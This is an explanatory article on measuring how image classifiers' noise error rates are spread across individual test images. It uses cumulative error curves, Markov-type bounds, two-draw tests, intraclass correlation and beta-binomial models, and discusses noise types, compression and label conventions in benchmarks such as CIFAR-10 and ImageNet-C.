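# How noise error rates are distributed across test images

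## The question behind an average noise error rate

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers measure its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labeled images not used in training. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection, has 10,000 small test photographs in ten classes. Real pictures are rarely perfect, so researchers also add random noise or other damage to the test images and measure accuracy again. They usually report the result as one average. For instance, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) lists average accuracy under each kind of damage and reports a 9.4% loss on the ImageNet photograph collection from glass-like blurring.

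Many different patterns of failure fit the same average. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images and tested it on new images with the same strength of noise. It labelled 77.5% of them correctly, so its error rate was 22.5%. The network might get each image wrong 22.5% of the time, or it might always fail on the same 22.5% of images and never on the rest.

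### The error rate of one image

The most common type of noise is additive Gaussian noise. The tester adds to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation, sigma, sets the strength of the noise. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a sigma of 0.1 moves about two thirds of them by less than 0.1. These shifts add up over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the straight-line distance between the original and a typical noisy copy is about sigma times the square root of 3,072, or 5.54 for a sigma of 0.1.

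Now fix one image, number i in the test set, with pixel values x_i and correct label y_i. Its noise error rate is the probability that the classifier f gives it a wrong label after a random perturbation δ:

p_i = P( f(x_i + δ) ≠ y_i )

Only the noise varies in this probability; the image and, by assumption, its correct label stay the same. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) calls this quantity the local probability of error around an image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses its complement, the probability that the predicted label stays correct, and calls that the probabilistic robustness of the input.

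The average noise error rate is the mean of p_i over all the images in the test set, and it equals one minus the accuracy in noise. Each error depends on two random draws, first of an image and then of the noise. Robey and colleagues write the average loss in noise as one expectation inside another, with the inner one taken over the noise for a fixed image and the outer one over images. Testers often add noise only once to each image and count the mistakes. This is a sound way to estimate the average, but it gives only one right or wrong answer per image, which is not enough to distinguish an image that fails 1% of the time from one that never fails.

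### Two test sets with the same average

Suppose a classifier has an average noise error rate of 1% on each of two test sets of 10,000 images. In the first, the even test set, every image has a noise error rate of 1%. In the second, the concentrated test set, 100 images have a noise error rate of 100% and the other 9,900 have a rate of 0%. Testing one noisy copy of each image produces about 100 errors on either set.

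A second pass with fresh noise distinguishes the two sets. In the concentrated set, the same 100 images fail again. About 100 images also fail in the even set, but almost all of them are different from those that failed the first time. The expected number that fail both passes is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

The contrast also has a standard form in statistics, the law of total variance. Score each trial 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and write p for the average noise error rate. Then:

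p(1 − p) = (variance of p_i across images) + (average of p_i(1 − p_i))

The left side depends only on the average error rate, so it is 0.0099 for both test sets, which average 1%. The right side splits that total between the noise and the choice of image. In the even set, every image has the same error rate, so all of it comes from the noise. In the concentrated set, all of it comes from the choice of image.

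*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same split for tests of language models, with questions in place of images and the model's randomly generated answers in place of noise draws. Wang points out that averaging over repeated answers reduces the variance from the answers but not the variance between questions. The same holds for images, and it affects how well an average estimates the error rate for the wider population the test images came from. After one pass, the standard error of the 1% figure is about 0.1 percentage points for either set. After a hundred passes, it falls to about 0.01 points for the even set but stays at 0.1 for the concentrated one, where only more images would reduce it.

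### Reading a cumulative error curve

A cumulative error curve shows the whole distribution. The horizontal axis is a threshold t, from 0 to 1, and the curve's height at t is the share of test images whose noise error rate is at least t. The curve starts at 100%, because every rate is at least zero, and never rises as t increases.

For the even test set, the curve stays at 100% up to t = 0.01 and then drops to zero. For the concentrated set, it drops immediately from 100% to 1% and stays there up to t = 1.

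| Threshold t | Even test set: share of images at or above t | Concentrated test set: share of images at or above t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% |

A vertical drop marks a group of images with the same error rate, and the depth of the drop is that group's share of the test set. Where the curve is level, no image has an error rate in that range. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 images always fail and the other 9,950 fail half a percent of the time. The average is again about 1%, but the curve has two steps. It holds at 100% up to t = 0.005, then drops to 0.5% and stays there to the right-hand edge. About half of all the errors come from those 50 images. Real test sets contain images with many different error rates, so their curves slope down gradually instead of dropping in a few large steps.

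The area under the curve equals the average noise error rate, provided the threshold axis is linear. For the even set, the area is a rectangle of full height and width 0.01. For the concentrated set, it is a rectangle of height 0.01 and full width. A logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies t by ten, shows very small rates better, but areas on it don't equal the average. The curve is also easy to confuse with the cumulative distribution function, which rises with t instead of falling because it gives the share of images at or below each value.

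### What depends on the difference

Anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use needs to know its probability of failure. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. They argue that a perfectly robust network is almost certainly unattainable and that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer needs to know how probable a failure is.

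Suppose the vehicle photographs the same object three times, with independent noise in each picture, and uses the majority label. If the objects on the road resemble the even test set, two or more of the three labels are wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five pictures, a majority of the labels are wrong about 0.001% of the time. If the objects resemble the concentrated set, voting doesn't help, because one object in a hundred gets a wrong label however many pictures the vehicle takes. The benefit would probably be smaller on a real road, since disturbances such as rain or a dirty lens persist from one picture to the next. Randomized smoothing uses this kind of vote to classify an image by the label its noisy copies receive most often. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the practical version, a majority vote over a chosen number of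 Gaussian noise samples.

An engineer can find the cause of the errors more easily in the concentrated test set, because there are only 100 pictures to inspect. They may share wrong labels, unusual lighting or some other feature. In the even set, the images that fail in one pass would be a random sample of the test set, so any pattern among them would be an accident. Fixing these errors would mean changing how the classifier handles noise in general, for example by training it on noisy images.

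Adding a second number to the average gives some idea of whether errors are spread evenly across images or concentrated in a few. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. They shifted each picture sideways by eight different amounts and counted how often the answer changed. It changed in 6.2% of all trials, and 16.8% of the pictures had at least one change. If every picture had an independent 6.2% chance of a change on each shift, about 40% of them would have had at least one. If the changes had occurred only on pictures whose answer changed on every shift, the share would have been 6.2%. The observed 16.8% is between the two but closer to the concentrated case, and the pictures with any change averaged about three changes in eight shifts.

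This evidence is only suggestive, because fixed shifts are not random draws and similar shifts are likely to have similar effects. The share of pictures with at least one change also depends on the number of attempts. Wani and colleagues rescaled each picture only once, so the two measures had to be equal, and both were 7.9%. A noise error rate does not depend on the number of attempts, because it is a probability per trial.

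Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues report the average alongside the share of images whose noise error rate stays within a stated tolerance. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks were trained with PGD and TRADES, which are forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered on purpose to cause errors. Under random shifts of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the PGD network has an average noise error rate of 0.37%, against 0.45% for the TRADES network. The PGD network also has fewer images with a rate above 10%, but the TRADES network has fewer above 1% (1.78% of images, against 1.99%). Which network looks better therefore depends on the tolerance. At each of these two thresholds, the networks differ by fewer than twenty images, too few to rank the methods confidently, and each network's figures cover only the images it labels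 correctly without noise.

A much wider gap appears in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026), which studies networks that turn images of tissue into numerical descriptions. The paper scores each image by how much closer its description lies to the same kind of tissue from another hospital than to a different kind of tissue from the same hospital. Two of the networks, Virchow2 and CONCH, have the same median score of 0.20, but the different tissue from the same hospital is at least as close for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. The score is a distance margin and involves no added noise, so this result shows how a single summary number can mislead but is not evidence about noise errors.

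### The question as Ford and colleagues put it

In an appendix titled "The Distribution of Error Rates in Noise", Ford and colleagues asked whether the reduced accuracy in noise could be due to only a few test points. They concluded that it was not, because even after training on noise, their models still made many errors around most of the test images. (The conference programme lists the same four authors in a different order, as Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019).)

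The same paper uses Φ (phi), a function that appears often in work on noise and classifiers. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from this distribution is at most z. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which means that 1% of draws fall at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

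Multiplying such a number by sigma gives a distance. Ford and colleagues use these distances to connect errors in noise with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies Φ⁻¹ to the probabilities of the labels that the classifier gives noisy copies of an image, and obtains a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label cannot change.

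Both uses apply Φ⁻¹ to the error probability of a single image. Using the average instead gives the correct value for the even test set, where Φ⁻¹ is −2.33 for every image. In the concentrated set, Φ⁻¹ is minus infinity for the 9,900 images that never fail and plus infinity for the 100 that always do, so the average gives the wrong value for every image.

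## What the average alone can rule out

The average noise error rate m (the p in the variance formula above) limits how the errors can be distributed, because no image can fail less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. If m is 20%, one pass over 10,000 images produces about 2,000 errors. Each image can contribute at most one error per pass, so at least 2,000 images must have a noise error rate above zero. If m is 1%, as few as 100 images could produce all the errors.

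### Two bounds

The same reasoning works at any threshold t, and the cumulative error curve gives a quick proof. The area under the curve is m, and the curve never rises. If a share C of the images have a rate of at least t, the curve is at least C high all the way from 0 to t. A rectangle of width t and height C therefore fits under it, so t × C is at most m:

share of images with p_i ≥ t is at most m / t

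This is Markov's inequality. For a bound in the other direction, let D be the share of images with a rate above t. The curve is at most 100% high to the left of t and at most D high to the right, so m is at most t + (1 − t) × D. Rearranging gives:

share of images with p_i > t is at least (m − t) / (1 − t)

Boston University's course handout *Probabilistic Inequalities* (2020) derives an equivalent result by applying Markov's inequality to the distance between a quantity and its maximum. In its example, the maximum possible score is 100 and the average is 75, so at most half of the students scored 50 or less.

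| Threshold t | m = 1%: share above t is at least | m = 1%: share at or above t is at most | m = 20%: share above t is at least | m = 20%: share at or above t is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 100% | 19.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 19.2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 22.2% |

If the average error rate is 1%, a small fraction of the images could cause all the errors, but this is impossible if the average is 20%. In that case, out of 10,000 images, more than 1,900 must fail over 1% of the time, and more than 1,100 must fail over 10% of the time. The average also limits how many images can have high error rates, and this limit is more useful when the average is low. At 1%, no more than 200 of the 10,000 images can fail half the time or more.

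Tightening either bound requires information beyond the average. A test set reaches the upper bound if a share m/t of its images fail at exactly the rate t and the rest never fail. It reaches the lower bound if a share (m − t)/(1 − t) always fail and the rest fail at exactly the rate t. The true share may be far from either bound. The handout shows this with n diners whose dishes sit on a spinning tray and n guests who get their hats back at random. In both cases one person on average gets the right item, so by Markov's inequality the chance that everyone does is at most 1/n. The actual chance is exactly 1/n for the tray but only 1/n! for the hats.

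### Share of errors and the Lorenz curve

An average of 20% could come from 2,000 images that always fail and 8,000 that never do, so it does not show that errors are spread evenly. A direct measure of concentration is a group's share of errors, which is the sum of p_i over the group divided by the sum over the whole test set. If the average is m, a group containing a fraction g of the images can produce at most g/m of the errors. At an average of 20%, the worst 1% of images therefore produce at most 5% of the errors.

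The Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz developed in 1905 to describe the distribution of wealth, can also show how noise errors are distributed across images. The tester sorts the images from the lowest error rate to the highest and plots the cumulative share of errors against the cumulative share of images. If every image has the same rate, the curve is a straight diagonal line. For the concentrated test set, the curve stays at zero for the first 99% of images, then climbs to 100%.

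Real test sets fall between these extremes, and the beta distribution is a convenient way to model them. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(10, 990) has a mean of 1%, and about nine in ten images have rates between 0.5% and 1.5%. Beta(1/99, 1) also has a mean of 1%, but most images have rates extremely close to zero.

The Lorenz curve of Beta(1/99, 1) is u^100, the cumulative share of errors up to position u when images are sorted from lowest to highest error rate and positions run from 0 to 1. The share of images with a rate of at most t is t^(1/99), so the image at position u has a rate of u^99. Adding up the rates as far as u and dividing by the total gives u^100. At u = 0.99 this is 0.37, so the top 1% of images account for 63% of the errors.

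| Images with the highest rates | Share of errors, all rates equal | Share of errors, Beta(10, 990) | Share of errors, Beta(1/99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 2% | 63% |
| Top 5% | 5% | 9% | 99.4% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 62% | over 99.9% |

### Adding noise twice

A tester can distinguish these cases with one extra pass. The two-draw test adds noise to each image twice, independently, and counts the images that fail both times. Image i fails both times with probability p_i², so the expected share of double failures, q, is the mean of p_i² over the test set. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of the error rates:

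variance of p_i = q − m²

With 10,000 images and an average error rate of 1%, the expected number of double failures is 1 for the even test set, 1.1 for Beta(10, 990), about 50 for Beta(1/99, 1) and 100 for the concentrated test set. If all rates are equal, five or more double failures occur in only about 0.4% of tests. The noise has to be new each time, because if the program restarts its random number generator from the same seed, every image that failed once will fail again and the errors will look completely concentrated.

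*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the idea with coins of unknown bias. Suppose someone flips many coins twice each, and a quarter of the coins land on each of the four possible sequences of heads and tails. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, because coins with different biases would produce more double heads and double tails. Two flips per coin are enough to tell whether the biases differ across many coins, though far too few to measure the bias of any one coin.

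The same arithmetic appears in software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several independently written programs and take a majority vote. They showed that the probability of two programs failing on the same input exceeds the product of their separate failure probabilities by the variance of the failure rate across inputs. Failures are therefore independent only if essentially every input is equally likely to cause one. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, draw two classifiers at random and call the probability that both are wrong the tandem loss. They prove that it equals the mean of the squared error rates, which is the same as q except that the classifiers are random instead of the noise.

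The rate of double failures, q, also gives a tighter bound on the share of images with high error rates. Applying Markov's inequality to p_i² shows that at most a share q/t² of the images have an error rate of at least t. This is tighter than m/t when t exceeds q/m, the probability that an image that failed the first time fails again. Masegosa and colleagues set t to one half to bound the errors of a majority vote. A vote over very many noisy copies of an image is wrong only if at least half of the labels are wrong, so it fails on at most a share 4q of the images. For the even test set this limit is 0.04%, compared with 2% from the average alone.

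The share of images with a rate above zero also has a lower limit, which is m²/q by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the average is 1% and 100 out of 10,000 images fail twice, at least 1% of images have a rate above zero. This minimum rises to 2% if 50 images fail twice, and to 100% if only one does. These figures treat q as known exactly, but a count of one or two double failures gives only a very rough estimate of it.

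### Repeating the test without clean errors

If a network mislabels an image before any noise is added (a clean error), it will often mislabel that image in both passes too. These images can make up most of the double failures even though noise did not cause the mistake. Clean errors are common enough to matter because even the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues used for comparison mislabels 5% of unperturbed test images, or about 500 in 10,000.

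Suppose the 500 images that the network mislabels without noise also always fail in noise, and the other 9,500 each fail 1.05% of the time. One pass produces about 600 errors, and about 501 images fail in both of two passes, so most of the errors seem to come from a small group. If the tester removes the 500 images, about 100 errors per pass and one double failure remain, which is what equal rates would produce. Both results are correct, but only the second describes how noise affects images that the network can otherwise label. The tester should also recalculate the average before applying the bounds, since removing the images lowers it from 6% to 1.05%.

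### Intraclass correlation and the beta-binomial model

The variance q − m² is hard to compare between test sets with different averages. Dividing it by its largest possible value, m(1 − m), gives the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the correlation between the results of two noise draws on the same image. The ICC is 0 for the even test set and 1 for the concentrated one. With an average of 1% and 50 double failures in 10,000 images, the ICC is 0.0049/0.0099, or about 0.49.

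Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculated the same quantity for language models answering mathematics problems. They used published records of up to 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models on two benchmarks, and found values from 0.41 to 0.61. Roughly half of the variance in whether an answer was correct therefore came from differences between problems. Intermediate values do occur in practice, then, although this is not evidence about images in noise.

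Bay and Yearick also calculate how much repeated draws help to estimate an average for the wider population of problems. For this purpose, n draws per problem are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC) independent draws, which never exceeds 1/ICC. At an ICC of 0.5, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about two independent ones. Measuring each image's error rate still takes many draws.

An ICC above zero also affects the number of failures per image. If every image had the same rate, the number of failures in n noisy copies would follow a binomial distribution with variance n × m(1 − m). Differences between images multiply this variance by 1 + (n − 1) × ICC. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion, and a common way to model it is the beta-binomial distribution. In this model, each image first receives an error rate from a beta distribution, and its noisy copies then fail independently at that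 rate. The ICC is 1/(α + β + 1), so two passes are enough to fit both parameters:

α + β = 1/ICC − 1, and α = m × (α + β)

For the example with 50 double failures, α is about 0.01 and β is about 1.01, so the distribution is very close to Beta(1/99, 1). This is only one way to estimate the ICC. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) reports more than 25 available estimators, including minor variations.

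Researchers now use the beta-binomial model for repeated outputs from language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adopts it because a plain binomial model, which treats repeated ratings of an item as independent once its true class is known, failed for every language model in the study. The beta-binomial assumes that repeated trials on an item are interchangeable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) fitted it to 15 language models, each tested on 2,365 items under 32 configurations. For 14 of them, the resulting ICC was within 0.05 of an estimate from a different method. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was 0.12. Its accuracy dropped when the prompt contained two worked examples, so its 32 results per item were not interchangeable. Pooling noise trials from several values of sigma would cause the same problem.

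### What two draws leave open

Two passes give the mean and variance of the error rates but not the shape of the cumulative curve. Each of the three test sets below has 10,000 images and produces about 100 errors per pass, with about 50 images that fail both.

| Error rates in the test set | Share of images at or above 0.1% | Share of images at or above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 images fail half the time, the rest never | 2% | 0% |
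| 50 images always fail, the rest fail 0.5% of the time | 100% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1/99, 1) | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The ICC is about 0.5 for all three, yet the share of images that fail at least once in a thousand trials ranges from 2% to 100%. Eckhardt and Lee had a similar objection to an earlier model that summarized software failures with a single correlation coefficient. They doubted that one number could describe how failure rates vary between inputs, and worked with the whole distribution.

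More draws narrow the possibilities gradually. Tian and colleagues prove that t draws per coin give no information beyond the averages of p_i, p_i², …, p_i^t. They also show that, for any method and any number of coins, some distributions make the expected area between the true and estimated cumulative curves exceed 1/(4t), which is 1/8 for two draws. If both curves have an average of 1%, the area between them is at most 0.02, so an error that large cannot occur. But area is a poor measure of accuracy at low thresholds. The first two test sets in the table differ by only about 0.01 in area but disagree about 98% of the images at a threshold of 0.1%.

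Small error rates are easy to miss even with a few more draws. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 questions for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, compared four runs of an agent based on GPT-5.1. The agent was right in some runs and wrong in others on 59% of the questions, and the paper describes the other 41% as deterministic. Four runs cannot establish that, since an agent with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right in all four runs 41% of the time.

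An image with a noise error rate of 0.1% fails both passes once in a million tests, so 10,000 such images would produce only 0.01 expected double failures. A fitted beta distribution assigns rates to images that never failed, but these rates depend on the formula rather than on observations. In Beta(1/99, 1), for instance, the median image has an error rate of about 10^−30, which no practical amount of noise sampling could confirm.

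## Choosing the noise, the correct label and the images

A noise error rate depends on the image, the classifier, the noise distribution and the definition of an error. Two testers can therefore get very different cumulative curves for the same classifier. Even a seemingly minor choice, such as the file format of the noisy images, can change the result completely.

### Types of noise

Gaussian noise is the usual choice and has the advantage that the formulas with Φ apply to it. Sigma has to stay fixed because drawing it at random for each copy, as testers often do in training, would average an image's error rates at many noise strengths into a single number.

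Uniform noise in a box shifts each pixel value independently by an amount between −a and a, with every amount in that range equally likely. No value moves by more than a, so if the noise makes the classifier mislabel an image it otherwise labels correctly, the noisy image is an adversarial example inside the box. The standard deviation of this noise is a/√3, so the shifts of up to 0.03 in PRBench have a standard deviation of about 0.017.

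Gaussian and uniform noise have almost the same effect on some classifiers. Linear classifiers compare weighted sums of the pixel values. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) shows that in images with very many pixels, any well-behaved noise that is independent from pixel to pixel acts on these sums like Gaussian noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found that for linear classifiers with random weights, robustness to both types of noise grows in the same way with the number of pixels. Neural networks are at best approximately linear around an image, so a tester should check that the two types of noise affect a network similarly before relying on this.

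Pepper noise turns random pixels black. Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, turns some pixels black and others white, and can imitate bit errors in a file. A tester can also restrict Gaussian noise to the principal components of the data, the directions in which the images differ most.

Ford and colleagues compared several types of noise on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The distortion in the table shifts pixels along a random flow field, and the last row uses the first 100 principal components.

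| Noise | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian, sigma = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random distortion, sigma = 1.0 | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Gaussian in 100 components, sigma = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |

The adversarially trained network did worse in every type of noise except the distortion. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the network seems to have learned, applying a threshold to the pixel values, which protects it against small changes to each pixel but not against other noise. They treat MNIST as a special case, since adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10.

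These averages are far enough apart to show that the curves differ too. By the bounds in the previous section, the adversarially trained network misclassifies at least 45% of the images more than half the time in pepper noise, while in Gaussian noise it misclassifies at most 43.6% of them half the time or more.

The last row also shows that the length of the perturbation is a poor predictor of the error rate. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.3 moves it a distance of about 8.4. Restricting the noise to 100 components reduces this distance to about 3.0 but raises the ordinary network's error rate from 3.1% to 36.7%, probably because the remaining noise lies in the directions that distinguish one digit from another.

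### The noise types of ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and speckle noise is an extra. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles. Shot and speckle noise are both stronger in bright parts of a picture and leave black pixels unchanged, so two images at the same setting can receive very different amounts of noise.

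The same severity level also means different things for different image sizes. YAMLE, a software library with code adapted from ImageNet-C, has these settings for the highest level:

| Noise | Effect on a pixel value x between 0 and 1 | Setting c, images over 64 pixels wide | Setting c, images up to 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds a normal draw with standard deviation c | 0.38 | 0.10 |
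| Shot | Draws a Poisson count with mean c × x, then divides it by c | 3 | 50 |
| Impulse | Replaces x with 0 or 1, with total probability c | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Speckle | Adds x times a normal draw with standard deviation c | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Impulse noise settings can also be misunderstood, because some programs replace whole pixels while others replace the red, green and blue values separately. At a setting of 0.27, separate replacement changes at least one value in about 61% of pixels.

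### Clipping, rounding and compression

Noise can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, and most programs then clip it to the nearest limit. Clipping hardly affects a mid-gray pixel at a sigma of 0.1, but at 0.38 it alters about 19% of that pixel's noisy values. For a black pixel, clipping resets about half of the noisy values to 0 at any sigma, because about half of the noise draws are negative. In an image made only of black and white, clipping shortens the typical perturbation by about 30% and reduces the contrast. High-contrast images therefore receive weaker noise than gray ones at the same nominal sigma.

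A tester can still use the formulas with Φ when noisy images are clipped, even though clipped noise is not Gaussian, by treating clipping as the first step of the classifier. The noise entering this combined system is still Gaussian. Clipping never moves a noisy image further from the original, so if the combined system misclassifies an input, the clipped input is a valid image, at least as close to the original, that the classifier itself gets wrong.

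Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file matters only for very weak noise. One level is about 0.004, which is small compared with a sigma of 0.1 but more than half of 0.00625, the weakest noise in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The scale of the pixel values matters at any noise strength. Many programs normalize images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, adding noise with a sigma of 0.1 after normalization is equivalent to adding noise with a sigma of 0.025 before it.

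Compression can have a much larger effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on Gaussian noise and tested it on images with Gaussian noise at the highest severity. It labelled 57% of the images correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the released files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

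Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 40.3% with noise added in memory to 36.6% on the released files, while the noise-trained network's fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. The extra compression in the files removed most of the apparent benefit of training on noise. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, found a similar pattern in a score that covers many kinds of damage. Training a ResNet-50 network on Gaussian noise improved the score by about 10% without the extra compression and by about 2% on the released files, although the first figure covers only 12 of the 15 kinds of damage.

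A per-image error rate requires many noisy copies of each image at each severity, but the released files contain only one. The tester therefore has to generate new noise, and can make the results repeatable by publishing the code and the random seeds. Anyone interested in compressed pictures can also compress each new copy and report that curve separately. The released files are still a good choice for comparing averages, because every tester uses identical pictures. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, strongly recommend them over noise applied in memory for this reason.

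### When noise hides the object

Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the correct label, but this becomes doubtful when the noise is strong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image models, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often obscures the object. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new network design, uses Gaussian noise with a sigma of up to 1.20, more than the range of pixel values.

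Extreme noise can also produce a misleading curve. Suppose the noise hides every picture and the classifier labels every noisy copy "frog". On a test set with ten equally common classes, the error rate is 0% for each frog image and 100% for every other image, so the curve stays level at 90% to the right-hand edge. The classifier's default answer alone produces this shape, which could be mistaken for a sharp division between robust and fragile images. To avoid this, a tester can look at a sample of noisy copies and choose a sigma at which people still recognize the objects.

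### True label or the classifier's own answer

The noise error rate p_i counts the classifier's labels that differ from the true label. Many papers instead count labels that differ from the classifier's own answer on the clean image. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the true label for ImageNet-C and the classifier's own answer for a companion benchmark that measures how often small disturbances change the prediction. Han and colleagues always use the classifier's own answer, as does *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019).

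The two conventions agree on images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, but they can differ on images it mislabels without noise (clean errors). If the classifier labels a cat as a dog in the original and in every noisy copy, the image has an error rate of 100% against the true label and a change rate of 0%. For any clean error, the two rates add up to at least 100%, because no copy can have both the correct label and the original wrong one.

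*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) mixes the conventions. It defines an adversarial example as a disturbed image whose predicted label differs from the true one, and robustness as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. It then equates robustness with the proportion of disturbed images that are not adversarial examples. The two are equal when the clean image is classified correctly, but the misclassified cat would score 100% by one definition and 0% by the other.

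As an example of the effect on the curve, suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly without noise. Each of those 9,500 has a noise error rate of 1%. Of the 500 images it mislabels without noise, 400 keep the same wrong label in every noisy copy. The other 100 keep their wrong label in half of the noisy copies and get the correct label in the other half.

| | Errors against the true label | Changes from the clean prediction | Only images with correct clean predictions |
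|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images at or above 0.1% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Share at or above 10% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Share at or above 90% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average rate | 5.45% | 1.45% | 1% |

Images that get the same wrong prediction with and without noise raise the right end of the true-label curve. If errors are instead counted as changes from the clean prediction, these images count as perfectly robust, which lowers the left end of the curve. The difference is clearest when the noise is very weak. As sigma approaches zero, the true-label curve flattens at the share of images misclassified without noise, while the changed-prediction curve falls to zero at every threshold above zero.

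Subtracting the clean error rate from the average does not solve the problem, because noise also corrects some clean errors, and these corrections cancel some of the new mistakes. In the example, the subtraction gives 5.45% − 5% = 0.45%, less than half the true error rate of the 9,500 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich use this kind of subtraction in their relative corruption error, which measures how much accuracy declines.

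The true label is the better choice for judging whether a system is safe to use, because a wrong answer does harm even if it is stable. Comparing with the clean prediction works on unlabeled images and avoids the problem of wrong labels in the test set. It also measures stability, which is useful in itself because erratic predictions undermine users' trust, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. A tester with labeled images can get most of both benefits by drawing one true-label curve for the whole test set and another that excludes images the model misclassifies without noise. Ford and colleagues mark those images differently, placing them at zero in a chart of the sigma at which each image reaches a 1% error rate.

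### Which images and which models

A full test set is best for finding small groups of fragile images. If 10 images out of 10,000 always fail, a random subsample of 1,000 has about a 35% chance of missing all of them. A subsample also makes the curve less precise. Where the curve's height is 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.1 with 10,000. But for the same amount of computation, a subsample allows more noise draws per image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) made a similar compromise, running most of its adversarial attacks on a tenth of the images, with every class equally represented, and showing larger error bars.

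Small images take less computation to test, but the results may not carry over to large ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of their work, reported that robustness on images 32 pixels wide did not predict robustness on larger images. The tester should also avoid images from the training set. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 77.5% accuracy on noisy test images scored 99.9% on noisy training images, so a curve drawn from the training set would have shown almost no errors.

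A classifier trained without noise shows how errors are distributed when the noise is unfamiliar, while one trained on the same noise shows which errors remain after that training. Ford and colleagues examined the second case in their appendix on error rates. Training on noise can lower most of the curve but slightly raise its right end, because it tends to cause more errors on clean images. In their ImageNet experiments, accuracy on clean images fell from 75.9% for the ordinary network to 74.2% after training at a sigma of 0.4, and to 72.4% at 0.8.

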